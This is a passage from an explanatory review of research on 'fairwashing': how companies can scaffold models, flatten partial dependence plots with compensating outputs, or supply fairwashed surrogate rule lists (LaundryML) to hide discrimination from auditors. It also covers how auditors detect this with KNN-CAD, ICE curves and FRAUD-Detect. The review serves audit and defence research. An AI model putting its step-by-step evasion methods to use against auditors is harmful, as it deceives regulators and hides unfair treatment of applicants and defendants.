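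On COMPAS and German Credit, the repair restored nearly all of the lost quality. It only partly worked for LIME on Communities and Crime with one decoy, where race appeared in second place more often but did not regain first place. For SHAP on the same dataset, the attack had barely changed the quality measure, so the improvement after repair is hard to interpret. The repair also lowered the quality of the LIME explanation from 0.21 to 0.16 when Carmichael and Scheirer applied it to the honest model on Communities and Crime.

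KNN-CAD performed almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS data, and the detection score became stable after about 1,000 queries, whereas LIME or SHAP would generate millions for a whole test set. Using fewer queries is useful because some companies charge for them, and a large number might reveal the audit.

#### A company that expects the check

Carmichael and Scheirer did not test KNN-CAD against a company that knows about it. Their scaffolded models were also easy to detect, since a random decoy contradicts the biased rule half the time. Mia and Pritom's harmless models were ordinary models that lacked one feature, so they would probably agree with the biased ones in most cases, leaving fewer contradictions for KNN-CAD to detect. Nobody seems to have tested KNN-CAD on Mia and Pritom's models.

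A company could also use the harmless rule on only some of the queries. Carmichael and Scheirer name this as a limitation and point to earlier research in which occasional manipulation was hard to detect. They also discuss a company that notices many similar queries in a row and treats them all as part of an audit. To counter this, they suggest mixing queries about different people so that consecutive ones have little in common.

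### Making the queries realistic

KNN-CAD lets LIME and SHAP produce unrealistic queries and then removes the suspicious answers. Several other defences try to produce queries that the recogniser can't tell from real cases. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020), an early attempt, replaced LIME's random noise with rows from a neural network trained to imitate the data. In its experiments with black-box and white-box attacks, this version detected bias more accurately than ordinary LIME.

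#### Data generators

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tried three data generators with both LIME and SHAP. The most successful builds a set of random decision trees from the training data. To make a new row, it follows a path down one of the trees and sets the features used along that path, which preserves some of the relationships between columns. It then fills in the remaining features from the real rows that ended up at the same point.

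This is one of the few defences tested on an informed attacker. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja gave the attackers the same generators and let them train their recognisers on the improved queries. They counted an attack as successful if the sensitive feature no longer ranked first. With the tree generator, LIME became considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit. SHAP was also most robust with this generator but remained easier to fool than LIME, perhaps because it still combines generated values with the real person's own. A neural network generator made LIME less robust than before, which the researchers attribute to poorly chosen settings.

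On Communities and Crime, the generators did not help LIME much. This dataset has 100 features, and some are shares of the same total, such as the percentages of white and Asian residents. A generator can easily produce shares that don't add up properly, and a recogniser can learn to spot them.

The attackers could also use the biased rule only when the recogniser classified a case as real with especially high confidence. In tests on COMPAS, this made race harder to find, but SHAP with the tree generator still found it often enough to warn a regulator. The drawback for the company is that more real people get the harmless rule.

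The same paper tested IME, an older method that also estimates Shapley values. IME replaces some of a person's values with values from the data and averages the changes in the prediction, without fitting a linear model. It was quite robust even without a generator, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend it for sensitive audits.

#### Neighbourhood SHAP

A simpler approach keeps the real background rows but gives more weight to those that resemble the person whose score the auditor is explaining. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, call this Neighbourhood SHAP. When SHAP fills in missing features from a background row, the row's weight is proportional to

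exp(−D² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the row and the person on those features, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With σ = 0.5, a row at a distance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.37, while a row at a distance of 2 gets about 0.0000001. A 20-year-old would therefore rarely receive thirty years of employment from somebody else's row.

The researchers trained new recognisers on these local queries, and the recognisers performed significantly worse as the neighbourhood shrank. The researchers also repeated the attack on a model trained on COMPAS and explained its predictions for ten randomly chosen people. Race had a larger share of the total than under ordinary SHAP, and the decoy had no effect. The test was small, with only ten people, one dataset and one value of σ.

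Neighbourhood SHAP also changes what is measured, by comparing a case with similar cases instead of the whole background set. In a dataset on bicycle rentals, warmer weather generally goes with more rentals, but among very hot days the relationship is slightly negative. For one hot day, SHAP gave temperature a positive value and Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one. Both values are correct, since the two methods compare the day with different sets of days.

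This difference could hide discrimination. Suppose the lender codes sex as 0 or 1, and the auditor explains the score of a low-earning woman with σ = 0.5. The background set contains equal numbers of men and women who match her in everything else. Ordinary SHAP gives sex a value of −0.2. In Neighbourhood SHAP, each man is at a distance of 1 and has a weight of 0.018, compared with 1 for each woman, so the value of sex shrinks to −0.007. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend comparing relative sizes, because all the values shrink in small neighbourhoods. But the value of sex might shrink faster than that of income, since there are usually people with slightly different incomes, while anyone of the other sex is at a distance of at least 1. The researchers suggest plotting the values for many choices of σ, which requires no extra queries.

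The values also add up to a different total, the person's score minus the average score among similar people. An auditor who averaged them over all the women could no longer use them to divide up the demographic parity gap.

#### Conditional sampling, knockoffs and constraints

Another way to get realistic rows is to take the missing features from people who share the known ones. If the known feature is "woman", SHAP would fill in a typical woman's income. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues point out that this method can assign importance to features the model doesn't use.

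For example, suppose the lender's model ignored sex and scored everybody as it scores men. The women would average 0.72 and the men 0.78, so with equal numbers the overall average would be 0.75. If SHAP considers sex first, learning that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected score by 0.03, because women in this file earn less. If it considers income first, learning her sex changes nothing. SHAP averages the two orders, so it gives sex a value of −0.015 even though the model never uses it. A defence of this kind could therefore make it look as if an honest company's model used sex.

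Baniecki and Biecek describe a defence by Blesch and colleagues that fills in missing features with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a column, made so that swapping any set of real columns with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. With perfect knockoffs, a row that mixes real and filled-in values would have the same distribution as a real row, and no recogniser could do better than chance on single queries. But making perfect knockoffs requires knowing the joint distribution of all the features, which in practice the auditor has to estimate. The published test against scaffolding used only credit data.

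Shrotri and colleagues introduced constrained LIME in 2022. The auditor writes rules that every query must obey, such as "nobody has worked for longer than they have been an adult". Baniecki and Biecek note that if the constrained and ordinary explanations differ, the model may be treating unrealistic rows differently from realistic ones. Carmichael and Scheirer object that experts have to write the rules by hand and that the method needs discrete data. They also mention EMaP, another explanation method, which changes cases only in directions that keep them close to the real data.

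### Combining LIME and SHAP

LIME withstands weak recognisers and SHAP declines only gradually, so combining them might offset the weaknesses of each. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the original COMPAS results almost exactly, then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value and used the product as the explanation. The combined method identified race in more than 80% of cases until the recogniser's F1 score reached about 0.75. Above that score, its identification rate fell more gradually than LIME's.

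The result is less encouraging than it sounds, because an attack that fools only one method can still make the product misleading. In the COMPAS example above, the attack reduced race's LIME coefficient to 0, so the product would be 0 regardless of the SHAP value. The paper also justifies multiplication by stating that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, as in the lender example. Two negative values give a positive product, so its sign no longer shows whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

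Chauhan and colleagues used recognisers built for LIME or for SHAP and did not train one against the combination. They acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison and leave it to future work. Mia and Pritom's joint recogniser, which fooled both methods, suggests that an attack designed for SHLIME would be feasible.

### Who supplies the reference data

Almost all of these defences need a trustworthy sample of real cases. KNN-CAD compares answers with real cases, data generators are trained on them, knockoffs copy their joint distribution, and Neighbourhood SHAP takes its background rows from them. Constrained LIME relies partly on experts instead, but they still have to know which combinations of values occur.

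In the published tests, the auditor has good data. Carmichael and Scheirer assume the auditor has collected real cases that are unlikely to overlap with the company's own training data, and they admit that such cases can be expensive or difficult to obtain. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja train the auditor's generator on the same data as the attacker's model. They argue that the law should require companies to hand over the training data of sensitive models.

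A legal duty would not help if the company could alter the data first. Suppose the lender rounds every income in the auditor's copy to the nearest 100 and builds its model to apply the harmless rule whenever an income is a multiple of 100, which few real applicants' incomes are. The auditor's reference cases would get the harmless rule, and so would most queries made from them. KNN-CAD would find that the queries agree with their neighbours, and rows from a data generator that reproduced the rounding would also trigger the harmless rule. No published test of these defences seems to include a company corrupting the reference data this way.

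## Models built to flatten their own partial dependence plots

A scaffolded model can also hide its bias in a partial dependence plot, but giving unrealistic inputs harmless scores is not enough. The plot averages over realistic and unrealistic rows, and the biased rule still scores the realistic ones. To hide the bias, the rule for unrealistic rows has to err in the opposite direction by just enough to cancel it. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) shows how to calculate the size of that error. Because the attack doesn't change the data, it can succeed even if the auditor computes the plot correctly on unaltered records.

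### Where the impossible drivers come from

The main experiment uses car insurance records that list each driver's age and years holding a licence. One driver is 69 and has held a licence for 39 years. When the auditor computes the PD plot at age 20, this driver becomes a 20-year-old with 39 years of driving experience. Most of the other rows become similarly impossible, because most policyholders have driven for longer than any 20-year-old could.

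Huang and Hooker, in *When AI Transparency Backfires*, point out that almost no real customer has such a combination of features, so a scaffolded model can treat these rows differently. The altered model is

a(x) = (1 − c(x)) × f(x) + c(x) × g(x).

Here f is the original, discriminatory model. The recogniser c outputs 0 for rows that look real and 1 for rows that don't, and g supplies the predictions when c outputs 1.

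Xin and colleagues train the recogniser to tell real rows from artificial ones, which they make by drawing each feature independently of the others. They use 30 artificial rows for every real one in the insurance data and 100 in their two other experiments. Slack and colleagues train theirs on the explanation method's own queries, but Xin and colleagues avoid this because many of a PD plot's rows are realistic. For example, changing a 41-year-old's age to 42 produces an ordinary driver.

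Every value in an artificial row also occurs somewhere in the training data, so the recogniser can't identify the row as artificial from a single unfamiliar value, such as an age of 34.7. It has to learn which values occur together. Xin and colleagues suspect that LIME was so easy to fool partly because its random noise produces unfamiliar values.

### The compensating output

Suppose the auditor sets the feature to a value z in every row. The recogniser flags a share λ of these rows as unrealistic, and f averages ρ on the rest. If the altered model gives each flagged row the same output γ, the height of the plot at z is

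PD(z) = (1 − λ) × ρ + λ × γ.

The company wants this to equal a target T. Solving for γ gives the compensating output:

γ = (T − (1 − λ) × ρ) / λ.

λ and ρ change along the axis, so the company calculates a separate γ for every value on the plot. The function g simply looks up the one that belongs to the row's age.

Suppose the recogniser flags 60 of 100 rows, the 40 realistic rows have an average score of 0.30, and the target average is 0.20. All 100 scores must then add up to 20. The realistic rows contribute 12, which leaves 8 for the flagged rows, or an unremarkable score of about 0.13 each.

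If it flags only 10 of 100 rows, the other 90 average 0.5, and the target is still 0.2, then all 100 outputs must total 20. The 90 realistic rows total 45, so the ten flagged rows would have to total −25, or −2.5 each. Probabilities can't be negative, so an auditor who looked at the individual scores would notice at once. Xin and colleagues list outputs outside the valid range among the limitations of their attack.

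A company could replace −2.5 with 0, but the plot would then stand at 0.45 instead of 0.2. In general, lowering the plot to T without negative scores requires

λ ≥ 1 − T/ρ.

The second example would need 60 unrealistic rows out of 100, while the first would have worked with 34.

This condition protects many plots. The lender in the first section could not use the attack to flatten its plot for sex, because its files include both men and women with low and high incomes. Changing the sex in any row gives another ordinary applicant, so λ is 0. The attack needs a feature that depends on the others strongly enough for some combinations to be rare or absent. Age in insurance records easily meets this requirement. Sex would be a better target if the lender's files also contained columns such as height, or many columns that each differ slightly between men and women.

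### Flattening several plots at once

Suppose the insurer wants flat plots for both the driver's age and the vehicle's value. The altered model receives a row but no information about which plot the auditor is computing, and flattening each plot requires different compensating outputs.

Xin and colleagues add a second recogniser that predicts which feature the auditor has changed. With two target features, it can predict age, vehicle value or neither. If it predicts "neither", the altered model returns the original prediction. A real customer therefore gets a compensating output only if both recognisers make a mistake. When the second recogniser picks the wrong feature, the row gets an output meant for the other plot, and the curve misses its target. The company calculates the compensating outputs before it trains the second recogniser, so they don't account for these errors.

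The method relies on the unrealistic rows from the two plots looking different. Age is related to driving experience, the no-claims bonus and the length of the policy, while a vehicle's value is related to its other characteristics, so their unrealistic rows are easy to tell apart. Rows for age and years of driving would probably be harder to separate, since a 20-year-old with 39 years of experience could come from either plot. For the same reason, an attack on the age plot alone is likely to distort the plot for years of driving too, which an auditor who looked only at the sensitive feature's plot would miss.

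### Results on insurance, COMPAS and simulated data

The insurance data come from a 2017 pricing competition of the French Institute of Actuaries and contain 99,918 policies after cleaning. The original model used boosted trees to predict the number of claims from 14 features. The researchers tried to flatten its plots for age and vehicle value to a line at the average prediction. They built the altered model on four fifths of the data and computed the plots on the remaining fifth, so the attack did not depend on knowing the auditor's rows.

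Huang's *Why AI interpretations might be lying to you* reproduces a version of the age plot in which the original curve rises from 0.140 to 0.160. After the attack, the curve is nearly flat at about 0.142. The original effect is modest, which makes it easier to hide. If the realistic rows averaged 0.160 at the top of the curve, then under the formula only about 11% of the rows would have to be unrealistic.

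Age and years with a licence have a correlation of 0.92 in these data, which also helps the attack. Judging from the sample rows they print, Xin and colleagues seem to have kept only drivers who got their licence after the age of 17, although their description states the reverse. This cleaning rule may have helped further by giving the recogniser a sharp line between possible and impossible drivers.

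COMPAS was a harder test. It had about 5,800 people, and the strongest correlation between age and any other feature was only 0.58 in absolute value. The original neural network predicted less reoffending for older people and for people of Asian or Native American descent. The altered model's plots for age and race were much flatter, and Xin and colleagues report that the attack still worked well. On both datasets, flattening two plots together worked about as well as flattening one at a time.

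The recogniser's training doesn't quite match its task here. The file contains the dates when each person entered and left jail, and drawing each column independently scrambles them, so a recogniser can learn to detect a release that comes before the arrest. The rows behind an age plot keep their real dates, so the recogniser can detect them only through the weaker relationships between age and the other columns.

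The third experiment used artificial data to test whether the attack needs strongly correlated features. Every pair of the six features had a correlation of 0.3. The outcome was the sum of the first five plus noise, and the sixth had no effect on it. Xin and colleagues tried to make the first feature's plot flat and the sixth's a line with a slope of 2, twice the slope of any feature that affects the outcome. The attack largely achieved both, and the altered model kept the original prediction for 92% of the test rows.

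A correlation of 0.3 means that one feature explains 9% of another's variance, but the other five together explain about 20%, and a recogniser can use all of them at once. It is still less accurate near the middle of the range, where an average value is compatible with almost any values of the other features. The manipulated curves bend there, which Xin and colleagues attribute to errors by the second recogniser. The simulation also favours the attack because its outcome can be any number, which allows a compensating output of −2.5 that would be impossible for a probability.

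A journal published the work in 2025 under a new title, and Huang reports in *When algorithms set your premium* that Hooker presented the attack again at an insurance workshop in June 2026. No independent test seems to have appeared since. The evidence that the attack works, and that the checks described below can reveal it, comes from the researchers who designed it.

### Keeping predictions or hitting the target

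The recogniser gives each row a score between 0 and 1, and the company chooses the threshold above which a row counts as unrealistic. A lower threshold flags more of the auditor's altered rows, which increases λ. The compensating outputs can then be moderate, and the curve lands closer to its target. But a lower threshold also flags more real customers, who lose the predictions the company wanted to keep.

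Xin and colleagues measure both sides of this trade-off. The first measure is the share of real test rows that keep their original prediction. The second is the accuracy of the attack,

1 − (distance from the new curve to the target) / (distance from the original curve to the target).

For example, if the original curve was 0.010 from the target on average and the new one is 0.001 from it, the accuracy is 90%. They tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and found that accuracy generally fell as the share of kept predictions rose. The age plot for the insurance data was a partial exception between 0.5 and 0.7. They attributed this to age having little influence in that model, which makes the accuracy less stable.

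The first measure counts the predictions that change but not the size of the changes. In the simulation, about 8% of the real rows received a compensating output, which could be extreme. At that rate, an insurer with 100,000 customers would misprice about 8,000 of them, most likely people with unusual histories, such as somebody who learned to drive at 60. Complaints from these customers could draw attention to the model.

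The overall share of kept predictions can also stay high when the predictions for a small group change. The COMPAS data have six racial categories, which appear equally often in the artificial rows. A group that makes up 1% of real defendants would make up 17% of the artificial rows, so the recogniser might flag people just for belonging to it. Its real members would then get the compensating output, and the share of kept predictions would fall by at most one percentage point. In that case, the attack would partly remove the discrimination it was supposed to hide, or replace it with something arbitrary.

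### The effect on permutation importance

Permutation importance shuffles a column, which produces the same kinds of unrealistic rows as a PD plot. The attack therefore changes permutation importance too, although Xin and colleagues did not design it to.

In the simulation, the first five features were about equally important to the original model. After the attack, the first feature was less important than the other four. The importance of the sixth feature rose significantly, although the true outcome does not depend on it. This happens because, when the auditor shuffles the sixth column, the recogniser flags some of the new rows, and the model's compensating outputs for those rows are far from the true outcomes. The error therefore rises, as it would if the model had relied on the sixth feature to predict the outcome.

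The estimates also varied more from one shuffle to the next, which Xin and colleagues attribute to the extreme compensating outputs. They repeated the shuffling fifty times. An auditor who also repeats it could treat unusually large variation as a warning sign, but some unmanipulated models also have unstable importance estimates.

A company could target permutation importance directly by making g rely on a legitimate feature. Xin and colleagues consider this feasible but less precise, since the final importance is harder to set in advance than the height of a curve. In some cases the company would only need to change the ranking. California's car insurance rules, for instance, require three mandatory factors to outweigh the optional ones.

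### Drawing every curve

The auditor's best chance of seeing the attack lies in the scores that a PD plot averages away. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the model's output for a single row as one feature changes:

ICE_i(z) = f(row i with the feature set to z).

The PD plot is the average of the ICE curves for all the rows, so an auditor who computed the plot has already made every query needed to draw them. If the company supplied only the finished plot, the auditor would still need to make those queries.

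In an altered model, each ICE curve follows the original model as long as the row looks realistic, then jumps to the compensating output. All the flagged rows get the same output at a given z, so their curves merge into a single line. In the first example above, 60 of 100 curves would meet at 0.13 while the others averaged 0.30. The anomaly was visible when Xin and colleagues drew all the ICE curves for age on COMPAS.

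The manipulation was much less visible when they drew only the 10th and 90th percentiles of the curves, a common way to simplify such a plot. Percentiles show the spread of scores at each age, but not whether individual curves jump or many of them coincide. If the recogniser flags fewer than 10% of the rows, even absurd scores can fall entirely outside the band.

However, auditors have good reasons not to plot every ICE curve. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against ICE plots for large numbers of cases because the overlapping lines become unreadable. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) describes the same "spaghetti plot" problem and notes that any summary of the curves, such as quantiles, needs its own justification. A random sample of complete curves would be a better compromise than percentiles. Among 50 curves, about 30 would show the jump in the first example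 and about 5 would in the second. The auditor could also count how many rows have exactly the same score at each value.

Adding ICE curves is still the standard advice for detecting a manipulated PD plot. The International Actuarial Association's *Questions from the Model Risk Management Webinar* (2025) recommends it in reply to a participant who asked whether any tools can identify such plots. However, Xin and colleagues warn that a company might vary their "naive" attack to make it less conspicuous, for example by shifting the original prediction for each flagged row by a fixed amount instead of giving all flagged rows the same score. The ICE curves would then no longer merge, though each would still jump where its row stopped looking realistic.

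### Correlation checks and additive models

Xin and colleagues also advise auditors to check how the features depend on each other before trusting a PD plot. Guidance for US insurance regulators already suggests asking for a table of correlations. Such a table can show where an attack would be easy, but not whether one has taken place, since age and driving experience are correlated in every insurer's data. Low correlations can also be falsely reassuring, because the attack in the simulation worked even though no pair of features had a correlation above 0.3.

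They also suggest comparing the plot with an additive model, which predicts by adding up one curve per feature. The auditor fits this model to the black box's predictions for real people. The altered black box still treats most real people as the original did, so the fitted curve for age should rise even though the PD plot is flat. A large discrepancy between the two would be a reason for suspicion.

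Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, offer a related test that needs no fitting. They add up a model's PD curves and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on unseen data. They prove that no other additive summary does better when the features are independent. The proof fails for dependent features, and on real datasets with such features, curves they built from SHAP values reproduced the predictions better than PD curves did.

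Unmanipulated models can therefore also fail this test when features are correlated, which is also when the attack works. The fitted additive model has a similar weakness. With a correlation of 0.92, few real drivers combine a high age with little experience, so the data barely separate the effect of age from that of experience. A mismatch is a good reason to draw the ICE curves, but it doesn't prove manipulation. Manipulation is also possible without a mismatch, since an effect as small as the one in the insurance data contributes little to the total.

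### Doing without the recogniser

Xin and colleagues assume that the auditor can't read the altered model's code, which would reveal two recognisers and a table of compensating outputs that would be hard to explain. They also mention that a company could instead retrain a single model on the real rows plus the unrealistic ones with their compensating outputs, though this would give it less control over the curve.

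Later research on honest models has made this option more practical. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, train a neural network to minimise

(1 − w) × (average squared prediction error) + w × (average squared distance between the PD plot and a chosen curve).

The weight w sets the importance of the curve. One use of the method is to teach a network what experts already know, for example that the strength of concrete grows with the logarithm of its age. This made the network's predictions more accurate when there were few training examples.

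A company could choose a flat line instead. If the feature is correlated with others, the first term mostly constrains the network on realistic rows, which leaves it free to satisfy the second term on unrealistic ones. But the published experiments give little evidence of how well this would work. Claes and colleagues found that their method tolerates a wrong curve as long as it is reasonably close to the truth, and a flat line isn't close when the feature has a strong effect. They also expect that the method could be adapted to ICE curves, which would let a company train its model to pass the check that exposes the simpler attack.

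Such a network would contain no separate switch, but the code that trained it would still include the second term. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) instead edited the internal values of tree-based models to reverse the decision for one chosen person without changing the decisions for the other people scored. This worked for all but one of the people they tried in four datasets, with almost no change in measured performance. They note that queries alone would not reveal the edit, but here too the training code would help to expose it. Running that code on the training data produces the unedited model.

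Even reading the code would not reveal that a company had trained many ordinary models and submitted the most convenient one. Chou and colleagues used this approach only to reverse individual decisions, but it could plausibly flatten PD plots too when features are correlated, since models that make similar predictions for real drivers may differ on impossible ones, such as a 20-year-old with 39 years of experience. To catch this, Chou and colleagues propose that the company register how it will choose a model before it trains any.

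## Explanations of something other than the rule that decides

In the attacks of the last few sections, the auditor queries the model that makes the decisions. A company can avoid this through the original form of fairwashing, in which it hands over a surrogate model instead. Aïvodji and colleagues studied a scenario in which a group of people complain about a company's decisions and demand an explanation. The company responds with a short set of rules that imitates the black box on the complainants' cases. No short set of rules can imitate a complex model perfectly, so the auditor has to tolerate some disagreement between the two, and the company chooses the cases on which they disagree.

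### Ten disagreements in 100 decisions

Suppose a lender has decided on 100 applications, 50 from men and 50 from women. It accepts men who earn at least 30,000 and women who earn at least 40,000. Thirty of the men and 28 of the women earn at least 30,000, but only 18 of the women earn at least 40,000. The lender accepts 60% of the men and 36% of the women, a gap of 24 percentage points.

The company tells the auditor that its model accepts anyone who earns at least 30,000. This rule matches the model's decisions for all the men and 40 of the women, which is 90 of the 100 decisions. The other ten decisions are for women who earn between 30,000 and 40,000, whom the model rejected because of their sex. The rule accepts these women, which brings its acceptance rate for women to 56% and its gap to only 0.04.

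The level of agreement, which researchers call fidelity, can't reveal this. A surrogate that wrongly accepted five men and five women would also have a fidelity of 90%, but its gap would still be 0.24. In general, disagreements can change the gap by as much as their share of all decisions divided by the affected group's share of all applicants, which here is 0.10/0.5, or 0.20. If only 20 of the 100 applicants were women, ten disagreements could change the gap by 0.50, so high fidelity limits the change least when the affected group is small.

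### How LaundryML finds a surrogate

Aïvodji and colleagues wrote an algorithm called LaundryML to search for such surrogates. It produces rule lists, which are sequences of if-then rules with a default answer for cases that no rule covers. LaundryML looks for lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × (share of disagreements) + β × (gap) + λ × (number of rules).

The weight β sets how much fairness matters compared with fidelity, and λ penalises long lists. The honest list, which states the lender's actual policy, has two rules and a default, no disagreements and a gap of 0.24. The fairwashed list has one rule and a default, 10% disagreement and a gap of 0.04. The algorithm selects the list with the lower score. With λ = 0.005 and β = 0.2, the honest list scores 0.058 and the fairwashed one 0.093, so it selects the honest list. Raising β to 0.5 changes the scores to 0.130 and 0.075, so it selects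 the fairwashed list.

The company may want several candidates, so LaundryML continues after it has found the best list:

1. Label the complainants' cases with the black box's decisions.
2. Find the rule list with the lowest score.
3. Ban one of the conditions in that list and find the best list without it. Do the same for each of the other conditions.
4. Take the best list found so far that is not yet among the candidates, and repeat step 3 on it.
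5. Stop after a set number of lists (50 in the experiments) and pick the most convenient.

The researchers tested this on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, with random forests as the black boxes. They kept the candidates whose gap was at most half of the black box's, then chose the one with the highest fidelity. They also used the auditing tool FairML to rank the features by their importance to each model.

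| | Adult (gender) | COMPAS (race) |
|---|---|---|
| Black box's gap | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Surrogate's gap | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Sensitive feature's rank in the black box | 2nd | 5th |
| Sensitive feature's rank in the surrogate | Last | 13th |

The COMPAS surrogate gets a quarter of the decisions wrong, and an auditor might well reject it for that reason. The Adult surrogate looks more convincing, but its task was easier. The models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and only about a quarter of the people in Adult do. A rule that predicted "no" for everybody would agree with a large majority of the black box's predictions and have no gap.

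### Explaining one decision at a time

A surrogate for the whole model has to explain every complainant's case with the same rules. If people complain separately, the company can give each one a different surrogate, which has to match the black box's decision for that person and should look fair among similar people. Aïvodji and colleagues defined "similar" as the nearest 10% of the group.

They tried this for 2,634 women in Adult and 285 Black defendants in COMPAS who had received an unfavourable prediction and whose neighbourhoods had a gap above 0.05. With β = 0.1, LaundryML found a matching surrogate for 93% of the women and all the defendants. With β = 0.9, it found one for everybody. The women's surrogates then had no gap, and the defendants' had at most half the black box's gap.

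This success rate is weak evidence of how persuasive the explanations would be. A rule that rejects everyone in the neighbourhood matches the decision for a rejected woman and treats men and women equally, so it would pass both tests. An applicant who knew that a similar man had been accepted would not believe it, but people who complain individually may have nobody to compare outcomes with.

### New people and new models

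A surrogate made for one group of complainants might fail on others, which an auditor could easily check. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four datasets, four kinds of black box and four definitions of fairness. They trained logistic regressions, decision trees and rule lists as surrogates, making each as faithful as possible while keeping its unfairness below a chosen limit. The table shows how faithful the logistic regressions remained when they were less than half as unfair as the black box, whichever definition and black box the researchers used.

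| Dataset | Black boxes' demographic parity gap | Fidelity of the surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.16–0.17 | Above 92% |
| Marketing | 0.09–0.10 | Above 96% |
| COMPAS | 0.24–0.28 | Above 81% |
| Default Credit | 0.02–0.03 | Above 90% |

COMPAS is the hardest test here, because the Default Credit models had little unfairness to hide and only about one in nine Marketing customers accepted the bank's offer. Still, surrogates built without a fairness constraint were only slightly more faithful to the model, so an auditor would not notice a suspicious drop in fidelity.

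The researchers then applied the surrogates to people whose data the company had not used to make them. Fidelity and unfairness were about the same as before. This makes sense for such simple models, since a rule like "accept anyone who earns at least 30,000" would describe next year's applicants about as well as this year's. An auditor who brings in a second group of complainants will therefore catch only some of the fairwashed surrogates, and the company can use the same explanation to justify later decisions.

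Companies often retrain their models, so the 2021 paper also checked whether a surrogate made for one black box fits another. In many cases it did, but in some it did not. On Adult, a surrogate that agreed with a neural network on 95% of cases agreed with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. That example involves very little fairwashing, though, because the neural network's gap in false positive rates was only 0.06 and the surrogate's was limited to 0.05.

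### Measuring how much room a company has

Since measuring fidelity can't reveal whether a surrogate is fairwashed, Aïvodji and colleagues proposed measuring how much unfairness a company could hide. They calculate the range of unfairness among all surrogates of a given type that reach a given fidelity. Statisticians call such a collection of similarly good models a Rashomon set. The company can fairwash if some of these surrogates have unfairness near zero, but not if all of them are about as unfair as the black box.

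In the lender example, a surrogate with 90% fidelity can bring the gap down to 0.04. At 95%, it can make only five mistakes, so its gap can't be lower than 0.14. An auditor could use such figures to decide what fidelity to demand.

The researchers calculated the range for logistic regressions with fidelities from 70% to 98%. The range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS, which fits the earlier finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult. The measure shows only whether a company has the opportunity to fairwash, so an honest company with a wide range would look just as risky as a dishonest one.

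### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

A fairwashed surrogate tends to make different mistakes for different groups, and Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), built a detector on this. Their method, FRAUD-Detect, needs the complainants' data, the decisions they received and the surrogate's answers for them. The complainants already have the decisions, so the auditor doesn't need access to the black box. For each group, the auditor calculates

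- T, the share of people accepted by the black box whom the surrogate also accepts, and
- F, the share of people rejected by the black box whom the surrogate accepts.

In the lender example, T is 100% for both groups. F is 0% for men but 31% for women, because the surrogate accepts ten of the 32 women whom the lender rejected. FRAUD-Detect uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to combine T, F and their complements (1 − T and 1 − F) into one number per pair of groups, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. With the men's rates first, the divergence is ln(1/0.69), or about 0.37. The paper's experiments used thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2, so this surrogate would trigger the alarm at any of them.

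The auditor could also calculate the gap in the actual decisions and compare it with the surrogate's gap, which takes no special method. Shamsabadi and colleagues reply that a difference between the two doesn't prove dishonesty, since an honest surrogate can also have a smaller gap than its black box. They show this with some algebra. If the black box accepts a share μ of a group, the surrogate accepts μT + (1 − μ)F. When T and F are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

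surrogate's gap = (T − F) × black box's gap.

An honest surrogate with T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 would therefore turn the lender's gap of 0.24 into 0.19. From this, the paper concludes that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing while the black box is unfair. That is too strong as a general claim, because a surrogate whose error rates differ between the groups can have the same gap as the black box, or a larger one. But the formula does show that a surrogate with equal error rates across the groups can still have a different gap from the black box.

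It also shows why FRAUD-Detect is hard to evade completely. Cutting the gap from 0.24 to 0.04 with equal error rates would require T − F to be one sixth. The surrogate could then agree with at most 60 of the lender's 100 decisions, and any auditor would reject it.

In practice, the auditor has to allow some divergence, and an informed company can exploit this. The researchers simulated a company that looks for the smallest gap it can show while keeping its explanation faithful and the divergence below the auditor's threshold. For one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, the company could hide the whole gap when the threshold was 0.2. When the threshold was 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107, so it could still hide half the gap, which is a lot for a detector the paper calls robust.

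A lower threshold would leave less room for fairwashing but wrongly flag a larger number of honest companies. The right level is hard to know in advance because the divergence depends on the dataset and on how unfair the black box is. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS, halving the gap made the divergence four times as large, but the change differed in other cases. An auditor normally sees only one surrogate and has no honest version to compare it with.

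### Picking the most convenient explanation

A company can mislead an auditor without building a surrogate, because different explanation methods often give conflicting explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* describes three ways to exploit this. The company can switch to a different type of explanation, such as from a surrogate to a PD plot. It can keep the type and change the settings or the software. Or, if the method involves chance, as LIME does, it can rerun the method until it likes the result. If sex appeared in 70% of LIME's explanations of a decision and the runs were independent, a company that ran it ten times would have a 97% chance of getting at least one explanation that omits sex.

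In one example, the paper applies several counterfactual methods to a person in an Australian dataset whom a model had refused credit. Eight of the methods found a change that would have led to approval. One changed only "bank account", another changed only "other investments", and a third changed four features, including time in employment. Only one of the eight changed the applicant's sex, and it also changed the other thirteen features.

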